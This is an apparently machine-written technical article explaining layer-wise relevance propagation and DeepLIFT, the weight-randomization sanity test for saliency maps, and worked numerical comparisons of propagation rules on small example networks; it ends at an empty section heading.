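# Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and DeepLIFT under Model Randomization

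## Relevance heatmaps and the randomization test

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT are methods for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. Both start from a number the network has computed, such as its score for "cat" on one photograph, and divide it backwards, layer by layer, until each pixel has a share, called its relevance. The relevances of all pixels can be displayed as a heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map, often with red for positive values and blue for negative ones.

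People use heatmaps to check whether a classifier relies on the right part of an image. Medical researchers, for instance, have used LRP to locate evidence for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Anyone using a heatmap this way assumes that it depends on what the network has learned. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed an easy way to test this assumption, which is to replace the learned weights with random numbers and see whether the heatmap changes.

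### From pixels to a logit and back

A feed-forward network computes in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one below. A unit $j$ multiplies the activations $a_i$ of the lower units by weights $w_{ij}$, adds the products together with a constant $b_j$ (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function. In most of the networks at issue here that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

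$$z_j=\sum_i a_i w_{ij}+b_j,\qquad a_j=\max(0,z_j).$$

The product $a_i w_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$. Convolutional layers, the usual kind for images, follow the same formula but use one small set of weights at every position. The top layer has one unit per class and no ReLU, and its raw output for a class is the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Explanation methods are generally applied before the softmax. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the logit of the chosen class as the quantity to explain.

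LRP treats the logit $f(x)$ as a fixed sum to divide. Writing $R_i^{(l)}$ for the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$, with the pixels as layer 1, the method asks that every layer hold the same total:

$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_i R_i^{(l+1)}=\sum_i R_i^{(l)}=\dots=\sum_i R_i^{(1)}.$$

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation splits each unit's relevance among the units that feed it. A lower unit's relevance is the sum of the portions it receives from above. Under the conservation principle, the portions of a unit's relevance add up to the original amount, but some rules satisfy this only approximately because biases or stabilising constants absorb part of the total.

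Conservation requires the relevance scores to sum to the classifier's output, but it doesn't determine how that total is divided among the features. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) gave a counterexample in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the paper that introduced LRP. In it, a linear classifier's score is divided in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. If two features contribute +3 and −1, the score is 2, and the features receive 1.5 and 0.5. The total is right, but the second feature, which counted against the class, now appears as evidence for it. Dividing the score by signed contributions would have given +3 and −1. A heatmap can therefore satisfy conservation and still mislead, depending on the rule used to divide the score.

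### What LRP and DeepLIFT were meant to explain

Bach and colleagues worked mainly at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and the Technical University of Berlin. They wanted one framework for explaining two kinds of image classifier then in use: neural networks and the older "Bag of Words" models, which count local visual patterns and pass the counts to a support vector machine. They argued that knowing where in the image the evidence lies is often more useful than a yes or no answer. They set the zero point of the explanation at $f(x)=0$, where the classifier is undecided, so positive relevance is evidence for the class and negative relevance is evidence against it. Their tests ranged from drawings of polygons and circles to a ready-made 15-layer network for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet challenge.

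Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy. "LRP" therefore names a family of rules, and a finding about one rule may not apply to another. This helps make sense of much of the later dispute over whether "LRP" fails the randomization test.

DeepLIFT was developed at Stanford a year later to address a problem with gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to a pixel measures how much a tiny change in that pixel would change the logit, and many heatmaps display this gradient or its product with the input. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) pointed out that a ReLU that is switched off can still carry information, even though its gradient is zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) gave an example in their follow-up, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. A small network's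 output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs equal 1, the gradient is zero for each and deleting either one alone doesn't change the output, even though the two inputs together produced all of it.

DeepLIFT's answer is to compare the actual input with a reference input, a neutral baseline that the user picks: an all-black image for handwritten digits, or average letter frequencies for DNA. What the method divides up is the difference between the two outputs. With $t$ for the output on the actual input and $t^0$ for the output on the reference, the shares $C_i$ of the input features must satisfy

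$$\sum_i C_i = t-t^0 .$$

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta. It corresponds to conservation in LRP, except that the scores sum to a change in the output rather than to the output itself. The scores also grow smoothly where gradient-based scores jump. For a single ReLU that switches on at an input of 10, the gradient times the input jumps from 0 to 10 at that point, while the difference from the reference rises gradually from 0.

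The 2016 paper tested DeepLIFT on two networks, one for small photographs and one trained to recognise DNA sequences containing both the GATA and CAGATG patterns. In the DNA sequence it plots, DeepLIFT marked both patterns, while the gradient-based scores missed GATA. The paper also gave an early argument that the original LRP rule reduces to the gradient times the input for networks of this kind, which matters for the randomization test.

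### The test step by step

Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a deep network, so heatmaps cannot be checked against one. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement, that an explanation of what a network has learned should generally differ between two networks with very different weights, because those networks compute different functions.

The procedure begins with a trained network, an image and a class. The experimenter computes the heatmap, replaces some of the weights by random draws, computes the heatmap again for the same image and class, and measures how similar the two are. There are two versions:

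- In cascading randomization the experimenter overwrites the top layer first, then the layer below it as well, and so on down until no trained weights remain. Each step yields a new heatmap to compare with the original.
- In independent randomization the experimenter overwrites one layer at a time and leaves all the others as trained, which isolates the influence of that layer.

During a cascade, the layers that still have trained weights respond to the image exactly as before, because activations flow only upwards. The random layers above them can change the heatmap only through the signal they pass down. If the heatmap stays the same, the method has lost that signal on the way down.

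For ImageNet, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the Inception v3 classifier block by block in 17 stages, including biases and normalization parameters. They also tested a small convolutional network and a plain multilayer network, both trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on clothing images (Fashion MNIST). They drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform one gave the same results. A companion test scrambled the training labels instead of the weights, to see whether heatmaps depend on the relation between images and labels. The dispute over LRP and DeepLIFT has centered on the weight randomization test.

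Four scores measured the similarity of two heatmaps.

**Signed Spearman rank correlation** sorts the pixels of each heatmap by relevance and compares the ranks. With $n$ pixels, no ties, and $d_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of pixel $i$,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

The rank correlation is 1 for maps with the same order, −1 for maps with the reverse order and around 0 for unrelated maps. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

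**Absolute Spearman rank correlation** is the same calculation applied to the heatmaps' absolute values. The choice matters because a heatmap multiplied by −1 has a signed correlation of −1 with the original but an absolute correlation of 1.

**Structural similarity (SSIM)** comes from research on image quality. It slides a small window over both images (5 pixels wide in this study) and compares mean brightness $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ inside it:

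$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)} .$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero, and the final score is the average over all windows. Identical images score 1.

**Histogram-of-gradients similarity** compares the edges in two heatmaps. It records the direction and strength of brightness changes in each cell of 16 by 16 pixels, then correlates the records of the two heatmaps. "Gradient" here means a change of brightness across the heatmap, not the gradient of the network.

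Adebayo and colleagues used the last two scores only for ImageNet, because digits and clothing on a blank background have rather artificial structure. To calibrate all four scores, they compared gradient heatmaps with pure Gaussian noise over 50 ImageNet images. The average similarity was within 0.002 of zero on every score, so a high value between a heatmap and noise does not arise by chance. Critics later asked whether the scores treat all kinds of heatmap fairly.

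### What changed and what did not

Plain gradient and GradCAM heatmaps both changed when the network's weights were randomized. GradCAM multiplies each feature map of the last convolutional layer by its average gradient and adds the results into a coarse map. The paper became known for its result on Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards every negative value that reaches a ReLU during the backward pass. The method's heatmaps are sharp and look convincing, but they hardly changed when the upper layers were randomized. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation heatmaps together, also failed the test.

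Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps that changed little under randomization with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model or training. They found that some heatmaps looked strikingly similar to this output, and warned that a viewer who sees the outline of a bird may mistake it for the reason the network classified the image as a bird.

Part of the Guided Backpropagation result was a programming error. When Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) repeated the experiment in *When Explanations Lie*, they obtained different heatmaps and confirmed a bug in the original code. The bug had kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM heatmaps identical even when the randomization reached the early layers. The central finding stands, because in their own run on VGG-16, another ImageNet network, the Guided Backpropagation heatmap still stayed the same after they randomized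 the last layer. However, the more dramatic illustrations are somewhat suspect. One shows a bone X-ray with virtually indistinguishable Guided Backpropagation heatmaps from a trained network and a network with entirely random weights, and the bug would produce this kind of total insensitivity.

The main text of the 2018 study tested the gradient times the input rather than LRP or DeepLIFT themselves. It cited a proof that this product equals both DeepLIFT and the epsilon rule of LRP in networks with only ReLUs and no biases. Inception v3 has biases, so the result is only a proxy even for these two methods. The appendix gives rank-correlation curves for DeepLIFT and the epsilon rule under cascading randomization on MNIST, with and without the signs of the attributions. The study did not test the LRP rules that favour positive contributions, and no equivalence with the gradient covers them.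 Sixt and colleagues tested those rules and reported failures well beyond Guided Backpropagation.

### Two kinds of insensitivity

A heatmap should depend on the image, the class and the model's weights. Randomizing the upper layers changes the weights while keeping the image and class fixed. If the heatmap barely changes, it is insensitive to the weights.

Another test keeps the image and every weight fixed but changes the class being explained. A heatmap that barely changes is class-insensitive. *What is relevant in a text document?* describes LRP as redistributing the score of each possible class separately, so its heatmaps should therefore differ between classes. Sixt and colleagues tested this on a photograph of a cat and a dog. With one of the positive-only LRP rules, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" were nearly identical. After normalisation, the absolute differences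 between them summed to 0.000371 over the whole image.

The two failures often occur together because the choice of class enters the backward pass only at the top layer, where it selects which logit to start from. If nothing above a certain layer can alter the heatmap, the choice of class cannot alter it either. However, a method can be insensitive to the class and still pass the randomization test. For example, a method that always explains the sum of all the logits would produce the same heatmap for cat and dog, but that heatmap could change completely when the weights are randomized.

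Class-insensitivity is also easy to overlook. Sixt and colleagues remark that images in the standard datasets contain a single kind of object, so a heatmap that highlights whatever is in the picture looks right for the correct class, and few people check the heatmap for another class. They add that people can always attribute an odd heatmap to the network rather than the explanation method.

The randomization test is a weak requirement. A program that fills the heatmap with random dots, using the network's weights to seed its random number generator, would get the best possible score, because any change to the weights gives an unrelated pattern. The test detects whether the heatmap depends on the weights, but not whether it depends on them in the right way. Adebayo and colleagues claimed no more than this. They offered the test as a way to rule out methods for certain tasks, such as debugging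 a model, and said explicitly that it was not a verdict on existing methods.

Even as a minimum requirement, the randomization test needs careful interpretation. Sixt and colleagues concede that for the Alzheimer's scans, a heatmap that ignores the later layers may do little harm, since local low-level features are enough to predict the disease and the scans contain no conflicting evidence. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) go further and argue that the choice of tasks confounded the original experiments, and that an unchanged heatmap therefore does not by itself show that the method ignores the model.

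## The propagation rules on one small network

An LRP rule is a formula for how much of a unit's relevance passes back to each unit in the layer below, so one unit is enough to compare the rules. The example here is a ReLU unit with no bias and three inputs, each with activation 1, whose weights are 1, 0.5 and −0.5. The inputs contribute 1, 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1, so the unit's activation after the ReLU is also 1. Its relevance is set to 1 as well. The first two inputs raise the unit's activation and the third lowers it, and the rules differ mainly in how much relevance they assign to the third.

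In the formulas below, $z_{ij}$ is the contribution $a_iw_{ij}$, and $z_j$ is again the sum of the contributions to unit $j$ and its bias $b_j$. $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ is the portion of unit $j$'s relevance $R_j$ that goes to unit $i$, so $R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$.

None of the LRP formulas contains the ReLU. They use only what enters the unit and the relevance $R_j$ it receives from above. Bach and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because the same formulas then work for functions that have no derivative. Replacing the ReLU with another function would change the result only through $R_j$.

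### LRP-0 and the epsilon rule

The LRP-0 rule shares relevance in proportion to the signed contributions:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j .$$

For the example unit, the portions are 1, 0.5 and −0.5. The input that lowered the unit's activation receives negative relevance. The signs flip when the unit's relevance is negative, so an input that lowers the activation of a unit that counts against the output receives positive relevance.

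LRP-0 conserves relevance except for what goes to the bias. Summing the portions gives

$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j}=R_j\left(1-\frac{b_j}{z_j}\right).$$

Adding a bias of 1 to the example unit would raise $z_j$ to 2, and the three inputs together would receive only half of the unit's relevance. A bias of −0.5 would lower $z_j$ to 0.5, and the inputs together would receive twice the unit's relevance. Bach and colleagues mention that one can spread the bias's share over the inputs if exact conservation matters.

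A more serious problem arises when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the third contribution were −1.49 instead of −0.5, $z_j$ would be 0.01, and a relevance of 1 would split into 100, 50 and −149. These portions still add up to 1, but the heatmap would show huge opposing values for a unit that barely fired.

The epsilon rule adds a constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator to prevent this:

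$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j .$$

The constant takes the sign of $z_j$ because adding a positive constant to a negative $z_j$ could bring the denominator closer to zero. We define $\mathrm{sign}(0)$ as 1. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, the example unit divides by 1.25 and passes down 0.8, 0.4 and −0.4. These sum to 0.8, so the constant absorbs 0.2. For the nearly cancelling unit, the portions shrink from 100, 50 and −149 to 3.8, 1.9 and −5.7, and the constant absorbs 96% of the relevance.

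Within one unit, $\varepsilon$ scales every portion by the same factor, so the proportions stay the same. It does change the balance between units, because a strongly active unit passes on most of its relevance and a weakly active one passes on little. As $\varepsilon$ becomes very large, the relevance passed on approaches zero. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the effect as sparsification and recommend the rule for the fully connected layers at the top of an image network and the convolutional layers just beneath them. They reserve LRP-0 for simple functions such as the very top layers, because in deep networks it becomes as noisy as the gradient.

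The effect of epsilon depends on its size relative to the activations. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used $\varepsilon=0.1$ at every layer of a ReLU network for the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. At that value, a unit with $z_j=1$ keeps 91% of its relevance and a unit with $z_j=0.1$ keeps half. The scores still resembled the gradient times the input but were distributed more smoothly.

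Both rules work without a reference input from the user, but they count an input's whole value as its contribution, which amounts to comparing it with zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* calls this an implicit zero reference.

### Treating positive and negative contributions differently

The z-plus rule ignores negative contributions and shares the relevance among the positive ones. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, derived it by treating each unit as a small function to approximate. With $z_{ij}^+=\max(0,z_{ij})$,

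$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^+}\,R_j .$$

The example unit's positive contributions add up to 1.5, so the portions are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. They sum to the unit's relevance, less any share that goes to a positive bias. No portion can exceed the unit's relevance, so the rule needs no stabilising constant.

The drawback is that the size of the third input's negative weight has no effect on the split. If the weight were −0.1 or −1.4 instead of −0.5, the portions of a relevance of 1 would still be 0.67, 0.33 and 0. An input that opposed the unit and an input with no connection to it both receive zero. The user doesn't choose a reference input, although the derivation implicitly compares each unit's inputs with a point specific to that unit.

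The alpha-beta rule brings the negative contributions back, in a separate account. With $z_{ij}^-=\min(0,z_{ij})$,

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\left(\alpha\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^+}-\beta\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^-}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1 .$$

Each fraction sums to 1 over the inputs, so the total is $\alpha-\beta$ times the unit's relevance, which equals the unit's relevance because $\alpha-\beta=1$. Setting $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ gives the z-plus rule, and the usual alternative is $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$. On the example unit, this alternative doubles the positive portions to 1.33 and 0.67 and gives −1 to the third input.

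That −1 is twice the size of the actual contribution, and it would be −1 for any negative contribution from the third input, even −0.001. In this rule, $\beta$ sets the total negative relevance, and the contributions determine only how it is split among the opposing inputs. If a unit has no negative contributions, the second fraction is 0/0. If a program treats that fraction as zero, the unit passes down $\alpha$ times its relevance, which is twice its relevance when $\alpha=2$.

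The sign of $\beta$ differs between papers. Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and required $\alpha+\beta=1$, so the setting above appears there as $\alpha=2$, $\beta=-1$. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) and *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) kept that convention, while Samek and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues use a minus sign. Using $\beta=-1$ in the formula with the minus sign would triple the relevance at every unit.

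The older convention also allows settings that the newer one normally excludes, such as $\alpha=\beta=\tfrac12$, for which Bach and colleagues worked out the conservation law. On the example unit, this setting gives the inputs shares of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5, so the input that lowered the unit's activation receives the largest positive share. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) avoid this case in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* by writing the weights as $1+\beta$ and $-\beta$ and requiring $\beta\ge 0$.

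The gamma rule is a compromise between LRP-0 and z-plus. It enlarges the positive weights and then shares the relevance in proportion to the altered contributions:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}+\gamma z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'}\left(z_{i'j}+\gamma z_{i'j}^+\right)}\,R_j .$$

This form assumes that activations are zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU, so that positive contributions come only from positive weights. With $\gamma=0$ the rule is LRP-0. With $\gamma=1$ the example unit's positive contributions double to 2 and 1, while the third stays at −0.5. Dividing by their sum, 2.5, gives portions of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2. With $\gamma=9$ the portions are 0.69, 0.34 and −0.03, close to the z-plus result. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) confirms that the rule agrees with z-plus as $\gamma$ goes to infinity.

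The gamma rule keeps more information about opposing inputs than z-plus does, since a larger negative weight still produces a larger negative portion. It also conserves relevance when there are no biases. However, Binder and colleagues warn that its denominator can come close to zero when $\gamma$ is small. For the nearly cancelling unit from before, the portions are 1.32, 0.66 and −0.99 with $\gamma=1$, but 40, 20 and −60 with $\gamma=0.01$.

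Montavon and colleagues supplied two rules for the input layer, where values may be negative. The $w^2$ rule distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights, regardless of the input values, and the $z^{\mathcal B}$ rule uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can have.

### DeepLIFT's multipliers

A DeepLIFT user chooses a reference input. Running this input through the network gives every other unit a reference activation, and $\Delta x$ is a unit's actual activation minus its reference activation.

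In place of relevance, the backward pass carries multipliers. If $C_{\Delta x\Delta t}$ is the share of the output difference $\Delta t$ that goes to $\Delta x$, the multiplier is the share per unit of difference:

$$m_{\Delta x\Delta t}=\frac{C_{\Delta x\Delta t}}{\Delta x}.$$

Shrikumar and colleagues compare this to a partial derivative taken over a finite step. Multipliers combine across layers as derivatives do. For inputs $x_i$, hidden units $y_j$ and a target $t$,

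$$m_{\Delta x_i\Delta t}=\sum_j m_{\Delta x_i\Delta y_j}\,m_{\Delta y_j\Delta t}.$$

Once the pass reaches the input layer, multiplying each multiplier by its $\Delta x_i$ gives the heatmap.

DeepLIFT treats the weighted sum and the ReLU as separate steps, and applies the linear rule to the sum. If $z=b+\sum_i w_ix_i$, then $\Delta z=\sum_i w_i\Delta x_i$, and the multiplier of each input is its weight. The bias is the same for the actual input and the reference, so it cancels and receives no share. In LRP-0, the bias can absorb or add relevance.

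The **Rescale rule** covers the nonlinear function $y=f(z)$. Since $z$ is the function's only input, it must account for all of $\Delta y$, and the multiplier is

$$m_{\Delta z\Delta y}=\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z}.$$

When $\Delta z$ is close to zero, DeepLIFT uses the gradient instead of the ratio $\Delta y/\Delta z$. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that DeepLIFT with these rules is ordinary backpropagation with $\Delta y/\Delta z$ in place of each nonlinear function's derivative. For a ReLU, the derivative is either 0 or 1, while the ratio can be any value from 0 to 1.

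With a reference input of (0, 0, 0), the example unit has $\Delta z=1$ and $\Delta y=1$. The multiplier is 1 and the shares are 1, 0.5 and −0.5, the same as under LRP-0. If the reference is (0, 0, 1) instead, its weighted sum is −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. Then $\Delta z$ is 1.5 and $\Delta y$ is still 1, so the multiplier is 2/3. The inputs differ from this reference by 1, 1 and 0, so their shares become 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

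These contributions match the z-plus results because the third input, the only one with a negative weight, equals its reference value and so contributes nothing. Rescale applies the same multiplier to positive and negative contributions, and it keeps a negative contribution as long as the input differs from its reference.

That equal treatment can hide an interaction between inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a network that computes the smaller of two numbers as $x_1-\max(0,x_1-x_2)$. For inputs 3 and 2 and a reference of zeros, the output is 2. Rescale assigns 0 to the first input and 2 to the second, although both inputs must be at least 2 to produce that output.

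The **RevealCancel rule** addresses this by giving the positive and negative parts of the difference their own multipliers. Let $\Delta z^+$ be the sum of all positive terms $w_i\Delta x_i$, $\Delta z^-$ the sum of the negative ones, and $z^0$ the value on the reference. The rule adds the two parts in both possible orders and averages their effects:

$$\Delta y^+=\tfrac12\big[f(z^0+\Delta z^+)-f(z^0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(z^0+\Delta z^-+\Delta z^+)-f(z^0+\Delta z^-)\big],$$

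$$\Delta y^-=\tfrac12\big[f(z^0+\Delta z^-)-f(z^0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(z^0+\Delta z^++\Delta z^-)-f(z^0+\Delta z^+)\big].$$

The multipliers are $\Delta y^+/\Delta z^+$ and $\Delta y^-/\Delta z^-$. This averaging over orders is the idea behind Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Here the players are the positive and negative parts, $\Delta z^+$ and $\Delta z^-$.

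On the example unit with a zero reference, $\Delta z^+$ is 1.5 and $\Delta z^-$ is −0.5. Adding the positive part first raises the activation from 0 to 1.5, and adding it second raises it from 0 to 1, so its average effect is 1.25. Adding the negative part first has no effect because the ReLU's output is already 0, and adding it second lowers the activation from 1.5 to 1, so its average effect is −0.25. The multipliers are 0.83 for the positive part and 0.5 for the negative part, and the inputs' shares are 0.83, 0.42 and −0.25. For the network that computes the smaller of 3 and 2, the same procedure gives each input a share of 1.

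Both rules satisfy summation-to-delta, and RevealCancel isn't always the better choice. A unit that stays below its threshold may be responding to noise, and RevealCancel can assign non-zero shares to its inputs where Rescale assigns none. Shrikumar and colleagues used the scores to choose which pixels to erase to turn one handwritten digit into another, and replacing RevealCancel with Rescale on various layers made the results worse. On simulated DNA sequences, they got less noise by using Rescale on the convolutional layers and RevealCancel on the fully connected layer.

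### The single unit under every rule

| Rule | Relevance of the three inputs | Sum | Negative contributions | Reference input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1, 0.5, −0.5 | 1 | Keeps them in proportion | None to choose |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon=0.25$ | 0.8, 0.4, −0.4 | 0.8 | Keeps them, shrunk like the positive ones | None to choose |
| Z-plus | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1 | Drops them | None to choose |
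| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ | 1.33, 0.67, −1 | 1 | Gives them a fixed total of $-\beta$ | None to choose |
| Gamma, $\gamma=1$ | 0.8, 0.4, −0.2 | 1 | Keeps them, with reduced weight | None to choose |
| Rescale | 1, 0.5, −0.5 | 1 | Same multiplier as the positive ones | (0, 0, 0) |
| Rescale | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1 | Same multiplier as the positive ones | (0, 0, 1) |
| RevealCancel | 0.83, 0.42, −0.25 | 1 | Separate multiplier | (0, 0, 0) |

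Without biases, and as long as no denominator is zero, every LRP rule in the table except epsilon conserves the full amount of relevance. The epsilon rule loses some by design, which Samek and colleagues justify as a way to improve the heatmap's signal-to-noise ratio. The formulas therefore don't support, as written, either Sarpong and Commey's statement that LRP satisfies conservation by construction or the statement in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* that only the gamma and alpha-beta rules can guarantee it.

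### Two layers on a ring

The example network has three units in each layer, because a single unit isn't enough to show how the rules behave when their results feed into one another. The positions in each layer form a ring, so position 1 follows position 3. Each unit receives weight 1 from its own position in the layer below, weight 0.5 from the next position and weight −0.5 from the one after that. The network has no biases. The values of the three top units are the class logits.

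With the input (1, 1, 1), every unit has contributions of 1, 0.5 and −0.5 and a value of 1, like the single unit above, however many layers the network has. The three logits are equal, so no class scores higher than another, but each logit depends on the inputs differently.

The weights fit in a matrix with one column for each upper unit and one row for each lower position:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&0.5\\0.5&1&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

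Because every activation and every sum is 1, the columns of $W$ are also the portions that LRP-0 assigns. The z-plus rule has its own matrix,

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.67&0&0.33\\0.33&0.67&0\\0&0.33&0.67\end{pmatrix}.$$

A backward pass starts with the relevance of the logits, (1, 0, 0) for class 1, and multiplies it by one such matrix per layer. Sixt et al. and Binder et al. both analyse LRP in this form. Binder et al. call a rule relevance conserving if every column of its matrix sums to 1, as the columns of $W$ and $P$ do.

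A small network has two layers of weights, one from the input to a hidden layer and one from the hidden layer to the logits. Starting from the logit of class 1, LRP-0 assigns the hidden units relevances of 1, 0.5 and −0.5. It then divides each hidden unit's relevance among the inputs.

| Hidden unit | Its relevance | To input 1 | To input 2 | To input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
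| 2 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |

The heatmap for class 1 is (0.5, 1.25, −0.75). Input 2 has the most relevance, although hidden unit 2, which is in the same position, has only half as much as hidden unit 1. Part of the reason is that input 2 reduces the activation of hidden unit 3, and hidden unit 3 lowers the class 1 score. This path adds 0.25 to input 2's relevance.

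Under the z-plus rule, the hidden units receive relevance of 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Hidden unit 1 passes 0.44 to input 1 and 0.22 to input 2. Hidden unit 2 passes 0.22 to input 2 and 0.11 to input 3. Hidden unit 3 passes nothing. Summing the relevance at each input gives the heatmap (0.44, 0.44, 0.11).

The network is small enough to write out, so we can check both heatmaps against it. As long as all hidden units stay active, the logit of class 1 is $0.5x_1+1.25x_2-0.75x_3$. Raising the third input from 1 to 1.1 lowers the logit from 1 to 0.925. LRP-0 gives that input −0.75, which matches its effect, but z-plus gives it 0.11, as if it were weak evidence for the class. This is because z-plus counts the one path on which both weights are positive, through hidden unit 2, and leaves out the two stronger paths that lower the logit. It also gives inputs 1 and 2 equal relevance, although the second has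 2.5 times the effect of the first. Sarpong and Commey describe a related problem in which some LRP rules can assign relevance to a feature that has no effect on the output.

For class 2, the same numbers move one place around the ring. LRP-0 gives (−0.75, 0.5, 1.25) and z-plus gives (0.11, 0.44, 0.44). So after two layers, both rules still give different values for different classes.

The other rules yield the following heatmaps for class 1.

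| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.50 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 1 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon=0.25$ | 0.32 | 0.80 | −0.48 | 0.64 |
| Z-plus | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ | 0.44 | 2.78 | −2.22 | 1 |
| Gamma, $\gamma=1$ | 0.48 | 0.68 | −0.16 | 1 |
| Rescale, reference (0, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 1 |
| Rescale, reference (0, 0, 1) | 0.17 | 1.08 | 0 | 1.25 |
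| RevealCancel, reference (0, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.96 | −0.46 | 1 |

The epsilon heatmap is the LRP-0 heatmap times 0.64, since each layer keeps 80% of the relevance it receives. The two heatmaps are exactly proportional here because all units in this network are equally active and so lose the same fraction. In a trained network, epsilon would weaken some paths more than others.

The positive alpha-beta values grow from a total of 2 after one layer to 3.22 after two, where negative values nearly balance them. Binder and colleagues prove that the positive values after $t$ layers add up to at most $2^{t-1}(1+\beta)^t$, which is 8 for two layers with $\beta=1$. With $\beta=0$, the total always stays between 0 and 1.

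The Rescale row for the reference (0, 0, 1) no longer matches z-plus. On that reference, the hidden activations are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the logit of class 1 is −0.25, so the shares must account for a difference of 1.25. The reference keeps the input with the negative weight for hidden unit 1 at its actual value, but for hidden unit 2 the negative weight belongs to input 1, which the reference sets to 0. No single reference input can isolate the opposing inputs of every unit, whereas z-plus drops them separately for each unit.

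Hidden unit 3 also shows why the Rescale rule needs the gradient as a fallback. The changes in inputs 1 and 2 cancel, so the unit's weighted sum is 1 on both the actual input and the reference, and the ratio $\Delta y/\Delta z$ is 0/0. Using the gradient, which is 1, as the multiplier gives the first two inputs shares of 0.17 and 1.08, while a multiplier of 0 would give them 0.42 and 0.83. Both pairs add up to 1.25, so summation-to-delta doesn't determine which multiplier to use.

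### Composite rules

An LRP rule needs only the relevance arriving from above and the contributions from below, so each layer can have its own rule. In Samek and colleagues' worked example on a photograph of a rooster, the fully connected layers use the epsilon rule and the convolutional layers use alpha-beta with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ (the z-plus rule). In the same chapter, all the relevance at a max-pooling unit goes to its largest input, which is the one the unit outputs, and average pooling is treated as a linear layer with equal positive weights. Batch normalization, which rescales activations, is merged into the neighbouring layer after training, before the backward pass begins.

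Applying LRP-0 to the upper layer of the ring network and z-plus to the lower one gives a small example of such a composite. For the logit of class 1, LRP-0 assigns the hidden units relevances of 1, 0.5 and −0.5, which the matrix $P$ maps to input relevances of (0.5, 0.67, −0.17). The third input again has negative relevance, even though z-plus drops negative contributions. The minus sign comes from hidden unit 3, which passes a third of its −0.5 to input 1 and two thirds to input 3. Z-plus preserves the sign of the relevance it redistributes, so the heatmap has no negative values only if the layers above produce none or positive relevance outweighs them on the way down.

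## When the epsilon and Rescale rules equal gradient times input

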